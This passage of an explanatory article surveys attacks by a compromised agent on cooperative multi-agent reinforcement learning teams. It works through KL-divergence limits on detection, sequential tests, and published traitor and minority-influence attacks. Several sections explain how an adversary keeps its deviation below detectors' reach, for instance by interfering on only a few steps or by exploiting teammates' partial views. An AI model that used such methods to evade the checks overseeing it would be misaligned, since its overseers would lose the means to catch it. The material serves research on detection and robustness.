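# Attacks through a compromised teammate: divergence from predicted behaviour and the chance of detection

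## What is a compromised teammate, and what do the others predict about it?

A compromised teammate is a member of a cooperating team whose actions or observations an adversary controls. The team members are mostly software agents trained together in simulation, and proposed uses include traffic lights, drone swarms, mobile networks and power grids. Training fits each agent's behaviour closely to that of the others. An adversary who controls one agent can exploit that fit, because the rest of the team keeps acting as if the agent will do its part. The fit can also expose the attack, because teammates that can predict the agent's normal behaviour can compare its actions with their predictions.

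The adversary therefore has to balance doing damage against staying close to what the teammates predict. Research on these attacks began in about 2020, and most of the evidence comes from simulated games.

### The team

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn at once and share one reward, so none can gain at another's expense. Each agent observes only part of the situation.

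The standard mathematical model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each time step, no agent fully observes the state of the world. Each agent receives its own observation and picks an action without consulting the others. The actions together move the world to a new state and produce a single reward for the whole team.

Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, writes this down as follows. There are n agents and a set of states S, and agent i has a set of actions Aᵢ and a set of observations Oᵢ. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) turns state s into state s′, and R(s, a) is the shared reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Agent i's history hᵢ is the list of its own past actions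 and observations. Its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that it takes action aᵢ after history hᵢ. The team's joint policy is the product of the individual ones:

π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

Training searches for the joint policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Because the joint policy is a product of the agents' individual policies, no agent's choice depends directly on another agent's history. Coordination must therefore come from training or from what the agents observe of one another while they run.

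Training is usually less restricted. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) describes a setup in which the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's history, but each finished policy may use only its own agent's history. This is centralised training for decentralised execution, which Amato calls the most common approach in the field.

### Why teammates have expectations

The reward depends on what all the agents do, so the best action for one depends on what the others are about to do. If a heavy item takes two agents to lift, walking over to it is useful only if the other agent comes too. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent on a team, like an agent on its own, must remember what it cannot see, but must also predict the others.

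The prediction is often implicit in a policy that works well only with the partners it had in training. Tessera and colleagues tested this with a small game for four agents. Each agent observes the last actions of its two neighbours, then chooses an action and guesses what the others will choose. The team's reward is the share of correct guesses. Agents with memory that had trained together scored 9.97. Agents that received no observations still scored around 9, so the team had almost certainly settled on a convention rather than reading one another's behaviour. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with agents that followed fixed rules, every version of the team fell below 5.

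Implicit expectations can be more detailed than a convention. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents in a cooking game alongside partners that differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The training objective did not include modelling the partner, yet a simple linear classifier could recover the partner's speeds from the agent's internal memory, and it became more accurate as the episode went on. It was much less accurate for agents that could not influence which task the partner did. A team member may therefore have a fairly detailed model of a colleague, or hardly any, depending on whether having one helped with the task.

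An implicit expectation produces no probabilities that a detector could compare with what the teammate did. The agent needs an explicit model to produce them. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built one in two parts. An encoder compresses the agent's own observations and past actions into a short summary, and a decoder turns the summary into a guess at the other agent's observation and a probability for each of its possible actions. The decoder is trained to match the other agent's real observations and actions. After training, the encoder uses only the agent's local information. Papoudakis and colleagues wanted to improve teamwork, so they discarded the decoder after training, but a detector would have to keep it. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026) places a similar decoder inside a world model, a network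 that learns to simulate how the environment unfolds. This decoder also outputs a distribution over the teammate's next action.

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied explicit prediction to security. In their scheme, every agent runs one trained predictor for each teammate and compares that teammate's actions with the predictor's output.

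### Why a correct prediction still differs from the true policy

The predicted policy is the set of probabilities that agent i assigns to agent j's next action, given agent i's own history. It is a different object from agent j's policy, which depends on agent j's history. Even an ideal predictor that knew πⱼ exactly would have to average over the histories that agent j might have had:

pᵢⱼ(a | hᵢ) = Σ Pr(hⱼ | hᵢ) × πⱼ(a | hⱼ), summed over all possible hⱼ

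Suppose agent j can see whether an enemy is on the left or the right, and moves towards it 90% of the time. Agent i cannot see the enemy and has no information about where it is, so its best prediction is that j is equally likely to move left or right. If agent i gets a clue that makes "left" 80% likely, its predicted probability that j moves left becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the enemy is on the left, the true probability is 0.9. The predicted and true distributions differ even though there has been no attack and the prediction is as good as agent i's information allows.

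In the version of the example without a clue, an agent that deliberately walks away from the enemy looks exactly as probable to agent i as one that walks towards it, so an adversary might go undetected. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that agents whose observations have little correlation cannot be expected to notice anomalies in each other's behaviour.

Learned predictors add their own errors. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) noted that under partial observation an agent must model others despite missing or wrong information, and found rather little work on learning models of behaviour under that condition. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) studies language-model planners that work with a partner in a simulated physical environment. Even complete observation, which removed most of the difficulty in predicting the details of the partner's next action, left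 the difficulty in predicting its type, because several actions were plausible and nothing the planner could observe settled which one the partner would pick. So a detector always has to judge a departure from predicted behaviour against the surprise that normal behaviour also causes. The usual measure of the departure is KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes.

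### What the adversary controls

An adversary can take over an agent in two ways. It can choose the agent's action at each step, overriding the agent's own policy, or it can leave the policy alone and corrupt its observations so that the policy itself produces the harmful action. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) took the second approach in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which they believed was the first study of cooperative MARL under attack. They altered the inputs of a single agent, arguing that an intruder in a distributed system can plausibly reach one node but not all of them.

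*BARD-MARL* (2026) gives examples of both in a network of traffic lights. Some compromised lights always show the same phase, which is a replaced action. Others receive inverted queue lengths or sensor readings with random noise added. The paper calls such lights "Byzantine", an older term from distributed computing for a component that may misbehave in arbitrary ways.

The two routes look the same to the neighbouring junctions. When a light holds green for an empty road, an intruder may be controlling it or it may be acting on a false reading, but the neighbours see the same green light either way. Kazari and colleagues use one detector for both attacks because the other agents can see abnormal behaviour only in the compromised agent's actions. A detector that checked the agent's incoming observations would miss an adversary who controlled the actions directly.

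Studies differ widely in what they assume the adversary knows. One step of the attack by Lin and colleagues only requires querying the agent's policy, while another, as they implemented it, requires the policy's internal parameters. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) say that most attacks in the literature assume access to those parameters or the means to train a substitute policy. They instead studied adversaries with access to only the agents' observations, or to nothing. A detector-aware attacker, at the other extreme, knows the teammates' predictions and the threshold at which they raise an alarm. Few real intruders would know that much, but researchers use this attacker as a worst case, reasoning that a detector able to cope with it can cope with weaker attackers.

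In the threat model of *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026), the teammates do not know which agent is compromised or what the adversary wants, and a deviation may come from a hardware or software fault with no adversary behind it. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly, 2022) also considers low-skill partners, which behave unexpectedly too but may call for a different response. A departure from predicted behaviour is therefore evidence that something has changed, but it does not identify the cause.

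An adversary can corrupt the prediction, which is different from making an agent depart from it. Agent i computes its prediction from its own history hᵢ, so an adversary that tampers with agent i's observations changes the prediction. A compromised agent j could then look normal, or a healthy one could look suspicious. Kazari and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the adversary reaches one agent and the others observe truthfully. (The compromised agent's actions do change the world that the others observe, but the observations remain accurate.) Andam and colleagues, by contrast, distort how the agents under attack perceive their environment in order to stop them collaborating. If such a distortion reached the monitoring agent, comparing actions with predictions would no longer be a sound test.

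### Measuring harm and detection

Attack impact is the loss of team reward or win rate that the attack causes. Its size can depend heavily on which measure is used. In experiments by Lin and colleagues on a StarCraft battle task, the same attack cut the team's reward by about half, from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%.

To compare tasks with different reward scales, Kazari and Dán define the severity of an attack as

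severity = (V_max − V_attack) / (V_max − V_min)

where V_max is the team's expected reward without an attack, V_attack the expected reward under this attack, and V_min the lowest expected reward that any policy of the compromised agent could cause while the others carry on as trained. If a team normally earns 20, the worst possible attack brings it down to 8 and a milder one to 17, the milder attack has a severity of 3/12, or 0.25. A severity of 1 means the most harm that this agent can do, which in some tasks may still leave the team with a fair reward.

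Two rates describe how well a detector works. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate, is the share of attacked episodes that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of normal episodes that it flags. Both depend on the threshold for flagging an episode. For example, a detector might give four normal episodes suspicion scores of 1, 2, 4 and 6, and four attacked episodes scores of 3, 5, 7 and 8.

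| Flag episodes scoring above | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 4.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 2.5 | 50% | 100% |

Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked episode scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Here the attacked episode scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. A detector that guessed at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

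A high AUC does not guarantee a useful detection rate at a false positive rate of, say, 1%, because the AUC covers all thresholds, including those with more false alarms than any team would tolerate. It can be computed only when the data include both compromised and uncompromised episodes or agents, so *BARD-MARL* reports none for its condition without compromised lights. The AUC also does not determine how the threshold is chosen. The detectors in *BARD-MARL* receive the true share of compromised agents and return that many suspects, but a deployed system would not know this share. Results also depend on how detections are counted. Kazari and colleagues count an attack as detected once any one teammate raises the alarm at any time step, so longer episodes and larger teams also create more chances for a false alarm.

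### The test environments

The same few simulated tasks recur throughout this research:

- The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) gives each agent one unit in a small battle against units run by the game's built-in AI, with five units a side in the scenario called 2s3z and ten in the one called MMM.
- Predator-prey, a task from the Multi-Particle Environment (MPE), has a group of agents chase a prey; Kazari and colleagues use three hunters, five possible actions and episodes of 25 steps.
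- In level-based foraging (LBF), agents on a grid collect food, and an item comes loose only if the levels of the agents standing next to it add up to at least the item's own level.

These tasks may be easier to predict than real teamwork. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) audited 37 scenarios from popular test suites, including StarCraft maps, and found that agents needed memory for high rewards in only 43%. In the rest, policies that reacted only to the current observation did as well. A teammate that only reacts is probably easier to model than one that reasons from a long private history, which would make detectors look better in simulation than they would elsewhere. MPE did best in the audit, but the three MPE tasks they describe do not include predator-prey, and the audit did not cover level-based foraging.

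## What does KL divergence say about the chance of detection?

Researchers favour KL divergence as the measure of a departure from predicted behaviour because of its direct link to statistical tests. The divergence sets a ceiling on the detection rate that any detector can reach at a given false positive rate, and it also determines roughly how many steps a good detector needs. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

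KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)), summed over all outcomes x

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical.

### A three-action example

Suppose an agent has three actions, A, B and C, and its teammates predict them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An adversary then takes control of the agent and plays the actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

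| Action | Predicted | Actual | ln(actual / predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.336 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.099 |

Weighting the last column by the actual probabilities gives

KL(actual‖predicted) = 0.5 × (−0.336) + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 1.099 ≈ 0.161 nats

Swapping the two distributions reverses the signs of the logarithms and changes the weights:

KL(predicted‖actual) = 0.7 × 0.336 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1.099) ≈ 0.126 nats

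The last column shows how strongly each action indicates whether the agent is compromised. Each C is evidence of an attack, each A is weaker evidence of normal behaviour, and B is evidence of neither. It takes more than three As to cancel one C. KL(actual‖predicted) is the average evidence of an attack per step when the agent is compromised, and KL(predicted‖actual) is the average evidence of normal behaviour per step when it is not.

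### Why the order matters

The two directions differ extremely when one distribution gives an action a probability of zero. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, illustrate this with a fair coin and a coin that always lands on heads. A single tail proves that the coin is fair, but no run of heads can prove that it is the other coin. The divergence of the fair coin from the always-heads coin is infinite, while the divergence in the other direction is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats.

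If teammates assign action C probability zero and the compromised agent sometimes plays it, KL(actual‖predicted) is infinite, because the formula divides by zero. They can then detect the attack from a single C, with no risk of a false alarm.

Detection can be unlikely even when KL(actual‖predicted) is infinite. Suppose the teammates correctly predict (0.8, 0.2, 0) and the compromised agent plays (0.79, 0.2, 0.01). Only playing C reveals the compromise, and the chance that the agent does so within ten steps is 9.6%. KL(predicted‖actual) is only 0.010 nats per step, which better reflects the low chance of detection.

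Learned predictors rarely output an exact zero, so in practice the divergence depends on how small their smallest probabilities are. If the compromised agent plays C 30% of the time, C contributes 1.02 nats to KL(actual‖predicted) when its predicted probability is 0.01, and 2.40 nats when it is 0.0001. A predictor is seldom trained on enough data to distinguish those two probabilities.

### How divergence accumulates

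A teammate watches a sequence of actions. By the chain rule, the divergence between whole sequences is the sum over time steps of the expected divergence at each step, given what has happened so far. The expectation is taken over histories drawn from the first distribution, so KL(actual‖predicted) weights situations by how often they arise under attack, and KL(predicted‖actual) weights them by how often they arise normally.

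If every step resembles the three-action example and the steps are independent, the per-step divergences add up. Over the 25 steps of a predator-prey episode, KL(actual‖predicted) totals 4.03 nats and KL(predicted‖actual) totals 3.14 nats.

An adversary can reduce the total by interfering less often, and the total falls faster than the rate of interference. Suppose it interferes at one step in five, chosen at random, and plays the normal policy otherwise. The agent's actions then have probabilities 0.66, 0.2 and 0.14, and KL(actual‖predicted) falls to 0.0083 nats per step, about a twentieth of its former value. Polyanskiy and Wu prove more generally that the divergence of a mixture of two distributions from the main one normally shrinks with the square of the other's share, as long as that share is small.

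### The best test

A detector must choose between two hypotheses, that the agent is behaving normally or that it is under attack. Assume for now that it knows the exact probabilities of each action in both cases, so that "predicted" means normal and "actual" means attacked. The detector can then add up the evidence in the last column of the table for every action it sees. This total is the log-likelihood ratio:

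Λ = Σ ln(attacked probability of the action / normal probability of the action), summed over the steps

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, comparing Λ with a threshold gives the highest possible detection rate for any false positive rate (if necessary, with a random choice when Λ equals the threshold). After one step of the example, the best detector with a false positive rate of 10% flags only C, and its detection rate is 30%. With a false positive rate of 5%, the best detector flags C half the time, and its detection rate falls to 15%.

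With more steps, the totals for normal and attacked behaviour move apart, falling by 0.126 per step on average in normal episodes and rising by 0.161 in attacked ones. Stein's lemma, which Polyanskiy and Wu prove for independent observations, describes the effect on the error rates:

- With the false positive rate held fixed, the share of missed attacks shrinks roughly as exp(−n × KL(normal‖attacked)) over n steps.
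- With the detection rate held fixed, the false positive rate shrinks roughly as exp(−n × KL(attacked‖normal)).

Each direction of the divergence thus governs one kind of error, but only in the limit of long sequences. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, point out that such limits guarantee nothing concrete for a finite number of samples, and show that the number needed can depend on which hypothesis is the rare one.

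The same example applies to a team in which one episode in a thousand is attacked. Suppose a compromised agent plays a forbidden action on 5% of steps and a normal agent never plays it. A detector that waits for the action needs 45 steps to catch 90% of attacks and never raises a false alarm. If instead the normal agent plays the action on 5% of steps and the compromised agent never does, the detector has to infer the attack from the action's absence. Reaching the same overall error rate then takes 180 steps, because attacks are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate would produce more false alarms than there are attacks.

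### How long detection takes

A detector in a running team can reach a decision before an episode ends. It can use the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, which updates Λ after every step. The detector stops and declares an attack if Λ reaches an upper threshold, or declares the agent normal if Λ reaches a lower one.

The upper threshold follows from the false alarm level. In normal behaviour, the likelihood ratio, exp(Λ), has an expected value of 1 after every step. In the example, the average factor by which one step multiplies it is

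0.7 × (0.5 / 0.7) + 0.2 × (0.2 / 0.2) + 0.1 × (0.3 / 0.1) = 1

A positive quantity that behaves like this reaches 100 in at most 1% of normal episodes, however long they last. A detector that raises the alarm when Λ reaches ln(100), or about 4.6, therefore has a false alarm level of at most 1%. Under attack, Λ rises by KL(attacked‖normal) per step on average, so

expected steps to alarm ≈ ln(1 / false alarm level) / KL(attacked‖normal)

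For the three-action example this gives 4.6 / 0.161, or about 29 steps. The true average is slightly higher because Λ usually overshoots the threshold. The last step adds at most 1.099 to Λ, so the average is at most 35 steps. Even this ideal detector would on average need longer than a 25-step episode. Against the adversary that interferes on one step in five, it would need more than 550 steps.

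The calculation assumes that the attack starts at the first step. If the adversary takes over after 40 normal steps, Λ has fallen to about −5 on average and takes another 31 steps to return to zero. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) rule avoids this delay by resetting Λ to zero whenever it becomes negative. Because a CUSUM detector that runs indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm, its users set the average time between false alarms instead of a false alarm level.

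Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, use this approach for a single agent whose actions an adversary alters on the way to the environment. The agent sees the resulting states but not the altered actions, so the relevant divergence is between the next-state distributions with and without the attack, averaged over the situations that arise under attack. The best achievable worst-case delay approaches

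delay ≈ ln(average time to a false alarm) / KL(attacked‖normal)

as false alarms become rarer, and CUSUM attains it. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the delay in the three-action example would be about 57 steps.

Russo and Proutiere use the result to criticise a common definition of a stealthy attack, which counts an attack as stealthy if each alteration is small by some measure of distance. They argue that limiting the size of alterations does not make an attack hard to detect, because the limit leaves out both the detection method and the dynamics of the process. For example, a steering command that is wrong by one degree is a small alteration, but it stands out if it takes a vehicle somewhere it would never normally go.

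### A ceiling for every detector

Divergence also limits detectors of every other design. Whatever a detector does with its observations, it ends by either raising the alarm or not. Processing data cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions, a result known as the data-processing inequality. The divergence between the alarm probabilities in normal and attacked episodes therefore cannot exceed the divergence between the observations themselves. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, state the result with α for the false positive rate and β for the share of missed attacks:

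d(α, β) = α × ln(α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) × ln((1 − α) / β) ≤ KL(normal‖attacked)

Suppose the cumulative divergence over an episode is 0.1 nats and the team accepts 5% false positives. At a detection rate (1 − β) of 20.6%, d(α, β) is −0.071 + 0.171 = 0.1, which is the limit set by the divergence. No detector can therefore exceed a detection rate of about 21%, however much computing power or training data it has.

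| Cumulative KL(normal‖attacked) | Highest possible detection rate at 5% false positives | Steps of the three-action example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 0.1 nats | 21% | less than 1 |
| 0.5 nats | 50% | 4 |
| 1 nat | 71% | 8 |
| 3 nats | 97% | 24 |

The best detector may fall well below these ceilings. Polyanskiy and Wu give the same inequality for the opposite direction, with the detection rate and the false positive rate swapped, so both ceilings apply and the lower one sets the limit. If KL(attacked‖normal) were also 0.1 nats, the ceiling would drop from 21% to 17%. For one step of the three-action example, the two ceilings are 23% and 21%, but the best test reaches only 15%.

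At zero divergence, normal and attacked observations have the same distribution, so every detector raises the alarm equally often in both cases and does no better than chance. Its false positive rate and miss rate sum to one. Any such pair of rates is possible, not only the one half each that Franzmeyer and colleagues state. For example, a detector that flags 5% of normal episodes also flags 5% of attacked ones, and one that flags everything catches every attack but also flags every normal episode.

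### The precedent in steganography

Franzmeyer and colleagues took the approach from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking data such as images. In 1998 Christian Cachin treated detection as a hypothesis test, in which an observer has to decide whether an image is innocent or carries a message. He measured a hiding scheme's security by KL(innocent‖carrying). A scheme with a divergence of at most ε is ε-secure, and one with a divergence of zero is perfectly secure. The inequality above then caps the observer's chance of finding the message.

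An attack on a team has the same structure, with normal behaviour in place of the innocent image and harmful behaviour in place of the hidden message. Franzmeyer and colleagues design attacks on a single agent's observations and limit KL(normal‖attacked), the same direction Cachin uses. Russo and Proutiere limit the opposite direction, KL(attacked‖normal). Figures in nats from the two papers are not directly comparable, both because the directions differ and because one figure describes a whole sequence of observations and the other an average step.

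### Total variation and Bhattacharyya distance

Total variation, like KL divergence, measures how much actual behaviour differs from predicted behaviour. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual probabilities of each action. In the three-action example it is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.2. It has the most direct meaning for detection, because the best detector's false positive rate and miss rate sum to exactly one minus the total variation. In the example, the test that flags only C has a 10% false positive rate and a 70% miss rate, which add up to 0.8.

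However, total variation does not add up over steps, so it is hard to compute for a long sequence. Researchers often bound it with KL divergence instead. Total variation is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality, and at most √(1 − exp(−KL)) by the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality. Pinsker's bound is the tighter of the two up to about 1.594 nats (*On f-Divergences*, 2018). From 2 nats onwards it rules nothing out, because it is at least 1 and total variation cannot exceed 1. At 0.1 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows a total variation of up to 0.22, and so a detection rate of up to 27% at 5% false positives. The inequality for d(α, β) gives a stricter limit of 21% because it uses the specific false positive rate.

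Bhattacharyya distance is minus the logarithm of the overlap between two distributions, where the overlap is the sum of √(P(x) × Q(x)) over all outcomes. In the example, the overlap is 0.965 and the distance is 0.036. The distance is the same in both directions, adds up over independent steps, and stays finite when only some actions have a probability of zero. The sum of the best detector's two error rates is between 1 − √(1 − overlap²) and the overlap.

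| Measure | One step | 25 steps | Sum of the best detector's error rates after 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.2 | no simple formula | exactly 1 − total variation |
| KL(predicted‖actual) | 0.126 | 3.14 | at least 0.02 |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.036 | 0.90 | between 0.09 and 0.41 |

In this case Bhattacharyya distance is more informative than KL divergence, because it also guarantees that a fairly good detector exists. Pensia and colleagues explain that the closely related Hellinger divergence (one minus the overlap) determines the number of samples needed, up to a constant factor, when both hypotheses are equally likely beforehand. KL divergence is more useful when one kind of error matters more than the other, as it does for a team that can tolerate few false alarms, and the expected time to an alarm follows directly from it.

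### An ideal detector and a real teammate

The upper limit on the chance of detection applies to any detector, including a real teammate. The expected time to alarm is calculated for a detector that knows both distributions exactly, and a real teammate knows neither. So although a small divergence guarantees that an attack is hard to detect, a real teammate may still miss an attack with a large divergence.

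Errors in the prediction can undo the guarantee on false alarms. Suppose the teammates predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), but the healthy agent plays (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The total Λ should fall in normal episodes, but here it rises by 0.018 per step. If the total carries over from one episode to the next, a detector built for a 1% false alarm level will eventually flag the healthy agent, after an average of 260 to 320 steps.

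A teammate also doesn't know what the adversary will do. A detector built for the attack in the example tests for extra Cs, but an adversary could instead play (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), replacing some As with Bs. This behaviour diverges from the prediction by 0.109 nats per step, about two thirds as much as the original attack. But Λ, still calculated for the original attack, falls by 0.058 per step, so the behaviour counts as evidence that the agent is normal. Without a known attack to test for, a teammate has to rely on how improbable the actions are under its own prediction, as the normality score does.

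A partial view reduces the divergence. If a teammate cannot tell B from C, the predicted probabilities are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for "B or C", the actual ones are 0.5 and 0.5, and KL(actual‖predicted) falls from 0.161 to 0.087 nats. If it cannot tell A from C, the predicted and actual probabilities are both 0.8 for "A or C" and 0.2 for B. The divergence is zero, so this teammate cannot detect the attack, although another with a better view might.

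A ceiling calculated from one teammate's observations does not apply to a team that pools what its members see. The team can instead use a ceiling calculated from the full record of states and actions, because every teammate's view is a function of that record. This ceiling may be far too high for any single teammate, since most of them see only a small part of what happens.

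## How does a compromised agent damage its team?

A compromised agent can damage its team by withholding its contribution or by leading its teammates into mistakes. The earliest attacks on cooperative teams were not designed to avoid detection, because their designers wanted to find out how much one member could harm a team.

### Learning the most harmful actions

Lin and colleagues attacked a team trained with QMIX. In this algorithm, each agent's network assigns a value to every available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. During training, a second network, the mixer, combines the values of the chosen actions into an estimate of the team's total reward.

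Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy for the compromised agent that minimises the expected sum of discounted team rewards. They kept the teammates' policies fixed, which makes the teammates part of the environment and leaves an ordinary single-agent problem. They chose this method over using the mixer to look up the action with the lowest estimated total because the mixer's training assumes that every agent takes its best action, so its estimates become unreliable when one agent misbehaves.

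They compared this policy with three simpler rules on the 2s3z map. For each rule, they directly controlled one of the team's five units for 500 games.

| How the adversary chose actions | Average team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest total according to the mixer | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Lowest value according to the agent's own network | 10.52 | 1.0% |
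| Policy trained to minimise team reward | 9.39 | 0% |

Random actions caused 84% as much reward loss as the trained policy. Under the two lowest-value rules, the compromised unit walked out of the enemy's sight and stayed there even after its team had lost, which left four units to fight five. The trained policy also made the unit hide at first, but sent it towards the enemy to die once the team was almost beaten. In some games the unit lured teammates away. An evenly matched battle is a poor test of how much a clever attack adds, because losing one unit's help is enough to lose the game.

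The second step of the attack alters the agent's observation, a list of 96 features that range from −1 to 1. A standard perturbation, which only makes the agent's preferred action less attractive, left the team winning 28.7% of its games, far more than under random actions. Lin and colleagues needed a perturbation that would make the agent take one particular action. Their method looks for two features that, when changed together, raise the value of the target action and lower the values of the others. It repeats the search until the agent chooses the target action, and takes larger steps if small ones fail.

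The search sometimes failed when the agent's network gave the target action a much lower value than the agent's preferred action, so Lin and colleagues added a penalty on that gap when they trained the adversarial policy. This reduced the average perturbation, summed over all 96 features, from 9.0 to 8.3. The attack then cut the team's reward by 10.62, almost as much as direct control did (10.65). The penalty also keeps the compromised agent closer to its normal preferences, although its purpose was to make the perturbation work, not to hide the attack.

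### Replacing the actions

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the actions of one agent, which they called the traitor. The traitor saw only its own observations. It earned reward when its own side took damage and lost reward when the enemy took damage. The researchers tested this attack on QMIX and on MAPPO, an algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly, and played 32 games per test.

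| Map | Algorithm | Normal win rate | Win rate with a traitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | QMIX | 96.9% | 0% |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 100% | 0% |
| 11m | QMIX | 100% | 6.25% |
| 11m | MAPPO | 100% | 0% |

The 11m results help separate the harm a traitor does from the loss of a unit. Guo and colleagues built this map with eleven marines a side, so that ten loyal marines would still face eleven enemies. On a standard StarCraft map with those numbers, trained teams win nearly every game, so being one marine short does not by itself make the battle unwinnable. The comparison is imperfect because those teams trained with ten marines, while the 11m teams trained with eleven and may have come to depend on the eleventh. Testing the same 11m team with that marine removed or idle would separate the two effects, but Guo and colleagues do not report such a test.

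A stronger adversary would know what its teammates are about to do. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) defines such an adversary mathematically. At each step, the team announces a joint action a, and the hidden compromised agents, a set B, may replace their own parts of it with u. The environment then executes (a₋B, u), where a₋B is the healthy agents' announced actions. The adversary may base u on the announcement and the public history. Guo and colleagues' traitor had to choose its actions without such an announcement.

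### How the harm spreads to teammates

When a compromised agent first acts, its teammates still behave as usual. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a given state, the total variation between the normal and attacked joint policies is at most the sum of the attacked agents' individual shifts. With one attacked agent, the two are equal, so if its policy shifts by 0.2, the joint policy does too. The harm spreads from the next step onwards, as the teammates respond to the situation the agent has changed.

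In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues argue that a compromised agent can use its own actions to create situations unlike those in training, so that its teammates' networks respond badly. They designed attacks to do this and used them against QMIX in a StarCraft battle with three marines a side, and against MADDPG, another algorithm with centralised training, in two Multi-Particle Environment tasks.

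In one of those tasks, cooperative navigation, three agents have to cover three landmarks without communicating. The compromised agent moved away from a landmark just before a teammate reached one. The teammate then stayed between the two empty landmarks for the rest of the episode. In StarCraft, the compromised marine sometimes led a teammate to start the fight and then ran away.

A teammate can also do harm by failing to respond to the compromised agent's behaviour. In the other task, physical deception, two agents spread out over two landmarks so that an opponent cannot tell which is the real target. When the compromised agent left the decoy, its teammate stayed on the target and so revealed which landmark was real, although the opponent did not always take advantage of this.

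Liu and colleagues compared four ways to choose the compromised agent's actions and varied the share of time steps on which the adversary interfered. The table gives results for an adversary that knew all the agents' policies. In physical deception, a greater distance to the target is worse for the team.

| Attack | Landmarks covered (25% / 100% of steps) | Distance to target (25% / 100% of steps) | StarCraft win rate (25% of steps) |
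|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.61 | 0.163 | 95.5% |
| Random policy at random steps | 1.31 / 0.50 | 0.225 / 0.540 | 32% |
| Interference when the agent strongly prefers one action | 1.31 / 0.56 | 0.418 / 0.688 | 18% |
| Greatest change in teammates' responses | 1.01 / 0.49 | 0.196 / 0.427 | 19% |
| Lowest team reward | 1.10 / 0.57 | 0.188 / 0.423 | 21% |

The team lost most StarCraft games with interference on a quarter of the steps, and all of them with interference on every step. The experiments measured rewards and task outcomes, not how unusual the teammates' network activations became, so they show the damage but don't test whether unfamiliar situations caused it.

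Liu and colleagues also suggest that detection models could miss similar attacks almost entirely, but they tested no detector. A teammate with good predictions would easily notice the second attack in the table. It interferes when the gap between the agent's most and least probable actions is large, which is when almost any substitute is surprising. If the agent normally takes its preferred action 95% of the time, every other action has a probability of at most 5%, and playing one for certain diverges from the prediction by at least ln(20), or 3.0 nats.

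### Steering teammates towards a joint failure

A teammate can behave differently without behaving worse, so Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, trained the adversary to steer each teammate towards a particular harmful action. They took the term "minority influence" from social psychology, where it means that a few people sway a majority.

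The method needs a measure of how much the compromised agent influences a teammate. An obvious candidate is the mutual information between the agent's action and the teammate's next action, which is a difference between two uncertainties:

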